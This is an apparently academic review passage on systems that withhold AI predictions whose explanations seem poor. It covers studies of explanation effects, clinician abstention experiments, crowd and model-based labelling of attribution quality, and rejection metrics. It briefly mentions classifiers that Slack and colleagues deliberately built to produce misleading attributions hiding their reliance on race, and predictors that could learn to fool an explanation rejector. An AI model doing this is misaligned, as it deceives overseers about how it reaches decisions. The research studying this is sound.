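Stradiotti and colleagues want decisions to rest on reasoning that a person has validated. In their example, a general practitioner uses an AI system to help diagnose melanoma. The system correctly advises against further action on a suspicious lesion and cites the lesion's size as a key factor. The doctor considers size irrelevant, so he or she distrusts the advice and orders unnecessary examinations.

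This example doesn't quite support the proposal. If the system had abstained, the doctor would still have been looking at a suspicious lesion, now with no advice at all, and might well have ordered the same examinations. The advice without the explanation could have prevented them. (Size is also one of the standard warning signs for melanoma, so the doctor may be the one who is mistaken.)

The general argument needs four premises:

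1. People act on explanations.
2. A poor explanation leads to worse decisions than no explanation.
3. The system can recognise a poor explanation before anyone sees it.
4. When the system withholds everything, the person decides at least as well as they would have with the prediction and the poor explanation.

If a poor explanation is worse than none, that is only a reason to hide the explanation. The argument also needs the fourth premise to give a reason to hide the prediction.

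### How explanations change decisions

Explanations influence people, often in favour of the AI's recommendation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who read explanations written by a language model followed its predictions more often but did not make more accurate decisions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases where the AI suggested a wrong answer after a participant had chosen the right one. Participants with no AI experience switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time when given text explanations. Bar charts misled experienced users the most, and they switched 59.0% of the time.

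Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who had little chance of checking the answer themselves. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave them difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each participant judged eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong. Here are the results for four of the five groups, with the last column worked out from the reported accuracy:

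| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

One-sided arguments made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that such explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for an argument in favour. With 25 people per group, the five-point difference in wrong answers accepted could also easily be due to chance.

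Other studies found that explanations helped. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People gained more from the AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002), but this compares different studies, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of clinical research, describes an experiment in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

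In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16% (95% confidence interval 0% to 33%). But they did not make people better at catching mistakes. Participants correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some studies found that explanations had almost no effect. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that an AI prediction tended to improve decisions, but adding an explanation brought no conclusive further benefit. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviewed clinical studies and found that the AI's correctness and clinicians' prior attitudes had more consistent effects than explanations did.

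Some of this variation probably depends on whether the explanation adds anything the person doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. All three kinds of explanation reliably helped people detect deceptive texts, but explanations did little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained hardly any information that readers lacked.

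### When the explanation itself is poor

Most of these experiments vary whether people see an explanation, not how good it is. The closest test of a poor attribution is *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026). Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 sets of patient records, and the researchers measured how far each dose was from the one recommended by a panel of specialists. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw the AI's dose, and finally saw the dose with an explanation based on Shapley values, with at least a week between rounds.

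The average error fell from 1.14 units of insulin to 1.01 with the dose alone and 0.89 with the explanation. Only the total improvement was statistically significant, and some of it may have come from seeing the same patients three times.

For ten cases, He and colleagues shuffled the attribution so that the scores belonged to the wrong features. Experts checked that none of the shuffled attributions made medical sense, and nobody told the clinicians about the change. The benefit of the AI system shrank and in places turned into harm, especially for junior doctors. This supports the second premise, but the evidence is thin. With eight clinicians and ten cases, a few unusual decisions could have a large effect. The measure of benefit also combined accuracy with confidence, so it could fall when a doctor sensibly became less confident after seeing a nonsensical attribution.

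Baer and colleagues describe three other experiments with deliberately wrong explanations. Morrison and colleagues found that these made people, particularly non-experts, worse at identifying birds. Spitzer and colleagues found that wrong explanations of architectural styles lowered participants' performance during the task and afterwards, when they worked without the AI. Cabitza and colleagues found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. The explanations in all three experiments were plainly wrong, but a real explainer will often produce ones that are only partly wrong and have a milder effect or none.

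There is less evidence that poor explanations make people reject good advice, as in the melanoma story. Baer and colleagues cite two studies in which nonsensical or inaccurate explanations reduced trust, but also three in which even incorrect explanations increased it. According to research described in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), most people who see a correct decision with a flawed explanation try to make sense of the explanation rather than immediately doubt the decision.

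*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured participants' accuracy after they saw an AI's prediction and again after they saw an explanation of it. Accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0% when the AI was right and stayed at 33.7% when it was wrong. The explanations were ordinary, not deliberately poor, and the study found no clear evidence that their effect depended on whether the AI was right.

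This is a problem for the July 2025 definition, because over-reliance comes from convincing explanations of wrong predictions, and a rejector trained on users' opinions would accept those. It would reject explanations that users object to, which cause harm mainly when people wrongly lose trust in a correct prediction. Even under the March 2026 definition, which includes a faithfulness test, a faithful and convincing explanation of a wrong prediction would pass, so stopping it requires a prediction rejector.

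### Hiding only the explanation

The obvious alternative to withholding a sound prediction with a poor explanation is to show the prediction alone. People seem to do fairly well without an explanation. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), participants who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence when assessing beer reviews were 89% accurate, compared with 82% for people working alone and 84% for the AI alone. Explaining the recommendation made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

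Similarly, in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, participants who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. More participants outperformed the AI in this group than in the groups that saw persuasive explanations.

Stradiotti and colleagues did not test this alternative. Their participants rated predictions and explanations but made no decisions with them, so the experiments can't show whether withholding either improves decisions.

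Whether to show the prediction alone should depend on why the explanation is poor. An unstable or unfaithful attribution is usually a fault of the explainer and gives little reason to doubt the prediction, so the system could show the prediction alone or try a better explainer. But if the attribution is faithful, stable and still implausible, the fault is probably in the predictor, as with the model that relies on the X-ray machine. Showing only the prediction would be the worst choice in that case, because the doctor would lose the one clue that something is wrong.

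In principle, the three separate labels in the March 2026 definition could support these different responses, but the system withholds everything whichever condition fails.

Withholding everything also hides a shortcut from the hospital's data scientists, unless they review the rejected cases. The LtX rule allows such a review because it covers only what the user sees, but the method doesn't include one. A hundred rejected attributions that all ranked the X-ray machine first would be hard to miss, whereas a single doctor might see only two or three.

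Stradiotti and colleagues also suggest, as future work, using the rejector during training to penalise models whose explanations reveal a shortcut. But the predictor could keep the shortcut and learn to produce attributions that look better. Slack and colleagues deliberately built classifiers that did this.

A third option is to show every prediction with a warning that its explanation may be unreliable. The closest evidence comes from the study by Palod and colleagues, in which the group that read arguments for and against each answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. But those participants had a specific counterargument to consider. A general warning gives readers nothing to check and is easy to ignore after they have seen it repeatedly.

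### Recognising a poor explanation in advance

The system can compute stability and faithfulness, but for plausibility it has to predict someone's opinion. The rejectors that Stradiotti and colleagues trained predict these opinions better than chance, though only modestly better on ratings from people who play and watch football.

The rule makes low-quality attributions harder to detect because r receives the attribution but not the input. A score of −0.03 for the nearest defender is far too small if the defender is one metre away, but it may be about right at ten metres. With only the five scores, the rejector can't distinguish between those shots unless the other scores reveal the difference. Adding the input usually made the rejector worse in tests. Stradiotti and colleagues suspect that they had too few labels for it to learn how the scores and the inputs relate.

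A rejector will therefore withhold some good explanations, along with predictions that would have helped. How much this matters depends on how well people perform without them.

### What people do when the system abstains

Researchers often assume that someone who gets no output from an AI system decides exactly as they would have without the system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states.

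The clinicians treated hypothetical patients, based on 45 real cases, who were in hospital with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. Each condition has its own treatment, and the AI made a separate prediction for each one. Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. A random half saw all the predictions. For the rest, the system withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect rejector, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". These are the results for the predictions that the system withheld or would have withheld:

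| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, although the remaining gap between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant. It eliminated nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments, which may be more harmful in respiratory failure.

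Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some clinicians took an abstention to mean the patient did not have the condition, although the clinicians had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Another possible cause is that the predictions still on the screen drew attention to other conditions. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before regained all of their lost accuracy, while those new to them regained only 3 of the 12 percentage points they had lost. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people.

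An earlier study by Bondi and colleagues was more encouraging. In a wildlife conservation task, the AI made one prediction per case and withheld it completely when it abstained, which reduced the harm from wrong predictions. The football model would work the same way, but a hospital system that makes several predictions per patient would be closer to the design that caused missed treatments.

Both studies concern wrong predictions. An LtX system also withholds correct ones, which can lead to worse decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation on average, and by more when the AI was better than the people. An organisation whose predictor is much better than its staff has the most to lose by handing cases back to them.

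A little algebra shows how certain the system should be before it abstains. Let q be the probability that the explanation is poor. Let L be the loss in decision accuracy from showing a prediction with a poor explanation instead of nothing, and G the gain from showing a prediction with a good explanation instead of nothing. Abstaining is worthwhile when

$$qL>(1-q)G,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>\frac{G}{G+L}$$

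Suppose clinicians are right 50% of the time with a poor explanation and 55% after an abstention, as in the last two columns of the table, and would be right 75% of the time with a good explanation. Then L is 5 points, G is 20, and the system should abstain only if the probability that the explanation is poor is above 80%. If clinicians were instead right 62% of the time after an abstention, as they are without AI, L would be 12, G would be 13, and the threshold would fall to 52%. The wording of the abstention message and training in how to interpret it could therefore matter as much as the quality of the rejector.

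The 50% in this example is for predictions that were nearly all wrong. A correct prediction with a poor explanation would probably do much less harm, and people might still decide better with it than with no prediction. In that case L would be negative, and abstaining would make decisions worse however certain the system was.

### What standards and European law require

Neither the best-known US guidance nor European data protection law requires a system to withhold badly explained predictions. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2021, includes a principle of "knowledge limits", under which a system should operate only in the conditions its developers intended and when it has enough confidence in its output. Stradiotti and colleagues cite this principle in support of LtX, but it concerns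 confidence in the output rather than the quality of the explanation, and the document isn't binding. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows them, people can generally ask for human intervention, and they have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". He and colleagues describe the law more broadly, as a duty to explain an algorithm before patient care. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22, which began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to tell the person how different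 data would have changed the result. The judgment doesn't prescribe feature attributions or any minimum quality score, but it does require the explanation to describe what really happened, so an unfaithful attribution would not satisfy it even if every user found it convincing.

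## Expert judgements as training data

A rejector learns from examples of experts' opinions of explanations. Stradiotti and colleagues ask each expert to judge an attribution z overall and to point out the relevance scores that look wrong. They turn the overall judgement into a quality label y, which is 0 for low-quality and 1 for high-quality. They use the marks on individual scores, or per-feature feedback, to make extra training examples, which are copies of the rated attributions with some relevance scores altered. Under the March 2026 definition, the overall judgement determines only whether the explanation is plausible.

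Stradiotti and colleagues collected real judgements once, from people who play and watch football. In their other experiments, a computer supplied the labels.

### Rating explanations of football shots

The predictor in the football study is an expected-goals model built with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, in this case 50 with a maximum depth of three. Stradiotti and colleagues trained it on 21,337 shots from the top English, French, German and Spanish leagues in 2015–16. They then explained its predictions for 1,050 shots from the top Italian league that season.

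The model is simpler than the ones clubs use, but it works reasonably well. Given a random goal and a random miss from the Italian shots, it rates the goal as the better chance 81% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.067. This is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a goal, 0 for a miss), so lower is better. If a tenth of the shots went in, predicting 10% every time would score 0.09.

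Its five features are the ones in the nine-metre example. Stradiotti and colleagues chose them because an annotator can see each one in a picture of the players' positions. They also avoided features with overlapping meanings, because they had found that strongly correlated features made explanations harder to judge. They computed the attributions with KernelSHAP, using a budget of 100 samples.

They recruited 175 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to live in one of eight European countries where football is popular, and to both watch and play it. After three practice rounds, each person completed 30 trials, which gave 5,250 ratings, or five per explanation. A trial went like this:

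1. The participant saw the players' positions and the predicted chance of a goal, along with a comparison to the 10% average, and rated their agreement with the prediction from 1 to 5.
2. A second picture added the attribution, with a blue arrow for each feature that raised the chance and a red arrow for each one that lowered it. The participant rated, again from 1 to 5, how far the explanation was "consistent with how you would explain the predicted probability of scoring".
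3. The participant could then tick any features that the AI was using incorrectly.

The first two questions are separate so that someone who dislikes the prediction doesn't rate the explanation lower because of it. A psychologist helped with the design. In two pilot studies, people tended to give the same explanation a similar score when they saw it again.

Each participant earned £3 for about 25 minutes, so the ratings cost £525 before fees, or 50p per explanation. A single expert working at the same pace would need nearly 15 hours to rate all 1,050 explanations. A football club could spare an expert for that long, but it is a lot of time for a specialist doctor.

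The ratings are harder to interpret because the pictures showed every player involved, while the model received information only about the goalkeeper and the nearest defender. If three defenders stood between the ball and the goal, a participant could reasonably object to an attribution that described the model perfectly.

### From 5,250 ratings to 718 labels

Stradiotti and colleagues removed participants who failed the attention checks, gave every explanation the same score or never marked a feature as wrong. That left 149 people and about 4,470 ratings, an average of 4.3 per explanation. They then dropped every explanation whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1.25, leaving 718 explanations. They labelled explanations with an average rating below 3 as low-quality and the rest as high-quality. They treated a relevance score as wrong if most annotators had marked it as wrong.

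These made-up ratings show what the rules do:

| Five ratings | Average | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2.8 | 1.0 | Low-quality |
| 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 | 3.2 | 1.0 | High-quality |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0.0 | High-quality |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | Dropped |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | Dropped |

In the first two rows, the label flips if one person changes their mind. An explanation that left everyone undecided is labelled high-quality. The last row is the oddest, because the explanation is dropped from the dataset even though four of the five people completely rejected it. If the fifth person misread the scale, the filter has removed one of the clearest examples of a bad explanation.

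The filter removed 332 explanations, almost a third of the total. Since these are missing from both the training and test data, the study measures performance only on explanations that people more or less agree about. A working system would also have to accept or reject the contested ones, and nobody knows how well it would do on those.

If people disagreed because they have different but reasonable views about what makes a good scoring chance, there is no single right label, and the rejector should learn from the person who will use it. Stradiotti and colleagues expect a single expert to be more consistent. The football study can't test this, because each participant rated only 30 explanations, too few to train a rejector for one person.

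Disagreement may also depend more on the raters than on what they are rating. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), 216 people rated explanations of film recommendations, with about 17 ratings for each explanation. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance), was between 0.04 and 0.11, depending on the type of explanation. People did not agree significantly more about explanations that language models had rated consistently, so the disagreement wasn't confined to a few ambiguous cases.

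People probably disagree more about films than about football. But if something similar happened in the football study, whether an explanation passed the filter depended partly on which five people saw it. A few raters would then have agreed by chance on some of the 718 explanations, and those labels would be less reliable than the small spread suggests. Collecting more ratings per explanation would help, as would keeping the contested explanations and training on the share of people who approved of each, instead of labelling each one yes or no.

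### Quality or agreement?

Participants rate whether the explanation matches the one they would have given, so the rating measures agreement. Agreement is a fair measure of plausibility but a poor measure of quality in any broader sense, because participants can't see how the model works. For example, someone who wrongly believes that the goalkeeper's position hardly matters will give a low rating to a correct attribution that marks it as important.

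The wording causes another difficulty. Participants had to explain the *predicted* probability, even if they thought it was wrong. If the model gives a shot a 1% chance and a participant would have said 20%, they have to imagine how to justify a number they don't believe, and it isn't obvious what a sensible answer would look like. The question about features is also ambiguous, because a feature can look misused when the model relies on it badly or when the attribution describes the model badly, and a tick doesn't show which.

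Asking a more general question may not help much. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites research in which people found explanations with no real content as satisfying as ones they could act on. In the study by Wardatzky and colleagues, people gave the highest ratings to explanations made up by a language model that had no information about the user's viewing history or how the system had picked the film.

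### PASTA

The other main attempt to learn human ratings of explanations is PASTA, which Kazmierczak and colleagues built for image classifiers. They explained predictions for 1,000 images using 20 techniques. Fourteen of the techniques produce heatmaps of the important parts of the image, and six produce lists of concepts such as "wheel" or "beak". Five annotators answered six questions about each of the roughly 21,100 explanations, giving 633,000 ratings.

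There were only 24 annotators, all in India and aged 19 to 37. They had training in deep learning and explanation techniques, and weekly meetings to clear up confusion. By contrast, the football study used many people who knew the subject, gave them a short set of instructions and collected 30 ratings from each.

Kazmierczak and colleagues then trained a model to predict the ratings. For a heatmap, a pretrained vision-language model converts the image, with the heatmap laid over it, into a list of numbers, and a small neural network turns these into a predicted rating. The target is the most common of the five votes. The test images and techniques did not appear in the training data. This table gives the rank correlation with that target for the best-performing version on the first question, and for a randomly chosen annotator:

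| Question, shortened | Learned score | One annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Is this how I would explain the predicted class? | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Can the explanation be trusted? | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Could people of any background understand it? | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| How much does it change if the image changes slightly? | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| How much does it change if the image changes a lot? | 0.20 | 0.79 |

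The last column somewhat overstates how well the annotators do, because each annotator's own vote helps decide the most common vote. Even allowing for this, the learned score is far behind, and it is only moderately good on the first two questions.

Annotators answered those two questions almost identically. The average was 2.83 for "is this how I would explain it" and 2.82 for "can it be trusted", and each technique's averages on the two questions were also close. Annotators seem to have trusted an explanation when it matched their own, which is a reason to doubt that the football participants would have answered a question about trust very differently.

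Kazmierczak and colleagues found some more direct evidence of this when they asked 15 of the annotators to write down what made them recognise the object in an image. Annotators tended to give slightly higher ratings to concept explanations that shared more words with their own descriptions.

They also compared the ratings with automated metrics. For the first question, the correlation with faithfulness was between −0.05 and 0.11, depending on how they altered the image and which correlation they used. Explanations that changed more when they added noise to the image got lower ratings, with correlations of about −0.25 to −0.33. Oddly, this correlation was weaker for the two questions about change. Simpler heatmaps, which concentrate on a small area, got slightly lower ratings, with a correlation of about −0.13, even though the complexity metric treats them as better.

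Near-zero correlations with faithfulness are to be expected if people judge explanations by their own reasoning. They also mean that training a system only to please people won't necessarily keep it accurate. When Kazmierczak and colleagues modified an explainer to choose heatmaps purely by their learned score, it began to highlight invented regions and leave out real ones.

A rejector for tabular data has a simpler task in some ways. PASTA has to handle many datasets and kinds of explanation, whereas Stradiotti and colleagues train a separate rejector for each dataset and need to judge only one explainer's output.

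### Labels from a second model

For the July 2025 experiments, Stradiotti and colleagues needed labels for eight public datasets, far more than they could ask people to rate. The predictor was a linear model. They also trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on each dataset and treated its attributions as an expert's. If the correlation between the two models' attributions for the same input was below 0.25, they labelled the predictor's attribution low-quality.

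Here is how that would work for the nine-metre shot, with made-up scores for the second model:

| Feature | Predictor's score | Second model's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | +0.12 | +0.02 | 0.10 |
| Angle between the posts | +0.07 | +0.10 | 0.03 |
| Goalkeeper to goal line | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.07 |
| Goalkeeper to midline | +0.06 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| Nearest defender | −0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

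The correlation is 0.20, so the attribution is low-quality. To simulate per-feature feedback, the procedure marks the features with the largest differences until they account for 75% of the total difference. Here the differences add up to 0.29, so the procedure marks the distance to goal and both goalkeeper distances, which together account for 0.25. For a high-quality attribution, the target is only 25%, on the assumption that an expert who likes an explanation will find less to correct.

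The second model was usually more accurate than the predictor, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for someone who knows more. On the four classification datasets, its balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on each class) averaged 0.76, against 0.69 for the predictor. But on *adult*, where the task is to predict people's incomes, the two performed equally well, so the "expert" there is just another model that reaches its predictions differently.

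Some of the low-quality labels may also come from sampling noise rather than differences in how the models make predictions. On *news*, which has 58 features, 48% of attributions were low-quality. KernelSHAP used only 100 samples, and noise in either attribution lowers the correlation between the two.

### Labels from lists of features

In March 2026, Stradiotti and colleagues switched to a simpler method for simulating plausibility. For each dataset, they listed some features that a good explanation should use and some that it should not. Let g be 1 for a feature on the first list, −1 for one on the second list and 0 for all the others. A listed feature is aligned if it should count and has a nonzero score, or if it should not count and has a score of exactly zero:

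$$\delta(z_i,g_i)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }(z_i\neq0\text{ and }g_i=1)\text{ or }(z_i=0\text{ and }g_i=-1)\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The alignment score α is the share of listed features that are aligned:

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\delta(z_i,g_i)$$

where n is the number of listed features. An explanation is plausible if α is above 0.5. The same test provides the per-feature feedback, with a listed feature counting as wrong if it isn't aligned.

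The *compas* data on criminal defendants have 12 features. Two of them, sex and race, are on the list of features that should not count, and the other list is empty. With n = 2, α can only be 0, 0.5 or 1:

- If sex and race both have a score of zero, α is 1 and the explanation is plausible.
- If one of them has a nonzero score, α is 0.5, which is not above 0.5, so the explanation is implausible.
- If both have nonzero scores, α is 0 and the explanation is implausible.

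An attribution therefore fails if it gives race a score of even 0.0001. The other ten scores make no difference, so an attribution could give a defendant's previous convictions a score of zero and still pass.

The same threshold is much more lenient on other datasets:

| Dataset and task | Should count | Should not count | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| *iknl*: will a breast cancer patient need surgery? | 7 clinical features from guidelines | 1 clinical feature | 5 of 8 |
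| *sleepstage*: is someone asleep or awake? | 4 ratios of brain-wave power | None | 3 of 4 |
| *celeba*: what gender is a celebrity? | None | Smiling, eyeglasses, blond hair | 2 of 3 |
| *adult*: does someone have a high income? | None | Sex, race, native country | 2 of 3 |
| *compas*: will a defendant reoffend? | None | Sex, race | 2 of 2 |

On *adult*, an explanation that relies on race can count as plausible, as long as sex and native country both have a score of zero. No expert concerned about discrimination would choose this rule, which results from using one threshold for lists of different lengths.

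The lists have some advantages over a second model. They come from clinical guidelines, research on sleep or widely shared views about fairness, and anyone can inspect them and disagree. Their weakness is that they depend on whether a score is exactly zero. Stradiotti and colleagues limit how many features can have a nonzero score in each explanation, so a zero may only mean that other features ranked higher. If a model relied on race a little, the explanation could omit race and still be labelled plausible. The attributions that Slack and colleagues designed to hide race could be labelled plausible in the same way.

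These labels are also much easier to learn than a person's opinions. The alignment rule depends only on z, which the rejector sees, so a few lines of code could reproduce the plausibility label perfectly. An organisation that could write that rule wouldn't need to train anything for this condition. Experts are useful as annotators because they notice problems that nobody thought to write down, and this simulation leaves out such problems.

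### Language models as raters

As a third substitute, Stradiotti and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta released in 2024, to rate the explanations, and applied a cut-off to turn the ratings into labels. These ratings are closer to human feedback than a fixed rule is, since the model can draw on general knowledge about income or crime, but they may not resemble an expert's.

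Wardatzky and colleagues included the same 8-billion-parameter Llama among the 14 language models they compared with people. The small models, with up to 30 billion parameters, gave higher ratings than the large ones and barely agreed with each other, with an alpha of 0.025. Alpha was higher but still low, at 0.213, for open models with at least 120 billion parameters. Larger models also tended to be closer to the human ratings, and Wardatzky and colleagues recommend using only models of at least 120 billion parameters. The closest model, a version of Grok, agreed only moderately with people, at 0.446.

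People and language models shared some weaknesses. Both gave higher ratings to longer explanations and to ones that were harder to read, and neither reliably noticed false content.

In *XAI-Arena*, a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, rated SHAP, LIME and other explanations. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings and an average error of 0.87 points on a seven-point scale. But the 48 people in the comparison all rated the same six explanations, from a single case about whether a customer would leave a phone company.

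A rejector also has to tell good attributions from bad ones when they all come from the same explainer, which is a different kind of judgement from the one *XAI-Arena* tested. In that study, the choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings, and the prompt named the method behind each explanation, so GPT-5.4 may have been rating SHAP's reputation as much as the explanation itself. The researchers also removed the features that each SHAP or LIME explanation ranked as most important and measured the change in the output. This change had a correlation of −0.13 with GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings, whereas a useful judge's ratings would have had a clearly positive correlation with it.

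Attributions are lists of numbers, which may make them harder for language models to judge. *Quality Without Usefulness* cites research in which language models matched human conclusions about broad qualities but were worse at checking numbers. Language models did better on a more verbal task in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), which compared them with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. Agreement between the models and the people was high on whether an explanation identified the cause and helped to fix it, and lower on whether it was brief enough, which was also what the people disagreed about most among themselves.

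*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) offers the best comparison with an individual expert. It tested whether language models would agree with a legal expert about the passages that supposedly explained a classifier's predictions in human rights cases. Giving the models examples of the expert's comments helped, and most then reached "fair" agreement on whether the passages were sufficient (a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This figure is uncertain because it comes from only 30 documents. The expert's judgements were stable across different sets of passages, while the models often contradicted each other about the same document.

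Language models can still help check that a rejector works with more than one source of labels, which is how Stradiotti and colleagues use Llama. Replacing an expert with a language model is harder to justify, because a team would first have to compare the model's ratings with the expert's on the team's own data. That comparison requires a reasonable number of the expert labels the team hoped to avoid collecting.

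## How rejection is measured

A team that has quality labels can train a rejector on some of them and test it on the rest. Most of the measures for such tests come from research on rejecting predictions.

### Accuracy, risk and coverage

Almost any system can raise its accuracy by answering only the easiest cases, so researchers vary the rejection threshold and plot how accuracy changes. An *accuracy–rejection curve* shows the accuracy on accepted cases at each rejection rate. A *risk–coverage curve* presents the same information as selective risk (the share of answers that are wrong) at each level of coverage (the share of cases the system answers).

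Suppose a system makes ten predictions, and those with the fifth- and sixth-highest confidence are wrong. If it answers only the top four, the risk is zero. If it answers the top six, the risk is 33%, and if it answers all ten, the risk is 20%. A random ranking would have an expected risk of 20% at every level of coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this constant risk as its baseline. It also reports how many cases a system can answer while keeping the risk below a target, which is often what an organisation wants to know.

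Hendrickx and colleagues describe three measures by Condessa and colleagues for evaluating a system at a single rejection rate. In the example below, ten of 100 predictions are wrong. One system rejects 20 predictions, including eight of the wrong ones, while another rejects only one, which is wrong.

| Measure | Cautious system | Lazy system |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality: accuracy on accepted cases | 97.5% | 90.9% |
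| Rejection quality: share of errors among rejected cases, relative to all cases | 4 times | 10 times |
| Combined quality: accepted and right, or rejected and wrong | 86% | 91% |

Hendrickx and colleagues warn that rejection quality favours systems that reject very little. Combined quality does too in this example, because it treats withholding a correct prediction as being as bad as releasing a wrong one. The cautious system catches seven more errors but withholds 12 correct predictions.

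### The area under the curve

To compare systems across all thresholds, most researchers use the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. Sort N predictions from most to least confident, and let e be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Then

$$R_k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i,\qquad \mathrm{AURC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}R_k$$

where R_k is the selective risk when the system answers the top k cases. Lower is better.

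*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) showed that AURC gives too much weight to confident mistakes. With ten predictions, a mistake on the most confident one adds 0.29 to the AURC, while a mistake on the least confident one adds 0.01. This is because R_k divides by the number of accepted cases, so if the system accepts only one case and gets it wrong, the risk is 100%.

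Their replacement divides by the total number of cases:

$$G_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i$$

The generalized risk, G_k, is the number of wrong answers the system gives divided by the number of all cases, including those it rejects. The area under this curve, AUGRC, is the average generalized risk over all thresholds. The next table compares the two areas for three made-up systems with ten predictions each. Its AUROC column gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

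| System | Positions of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B | 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| C | 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

A and B have the same accuracy and AUROC, yet A's AURC is twice as high. C is less accurate than A and ranks its predictions worse, but it has a better AURC. AUGRC avoids both problems because it depends only on accuracy (acc) and AUROC:

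$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\cdot\mathrm{acc}\cdot(1-\mathrm{acc})+\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{acc})^2$$

For A and B, this gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.10.

The choice of metric matters on real data too. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On one dataset, AURC gave a better score to a method with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking, because the other method had made a few very confident mistakes. Most of the images behind such mistakes were ambiguous or mislabelled. Labels for explanations are probably noisier than labels for images, so AURC would be a risky choice for evaluating an explanation rejector.

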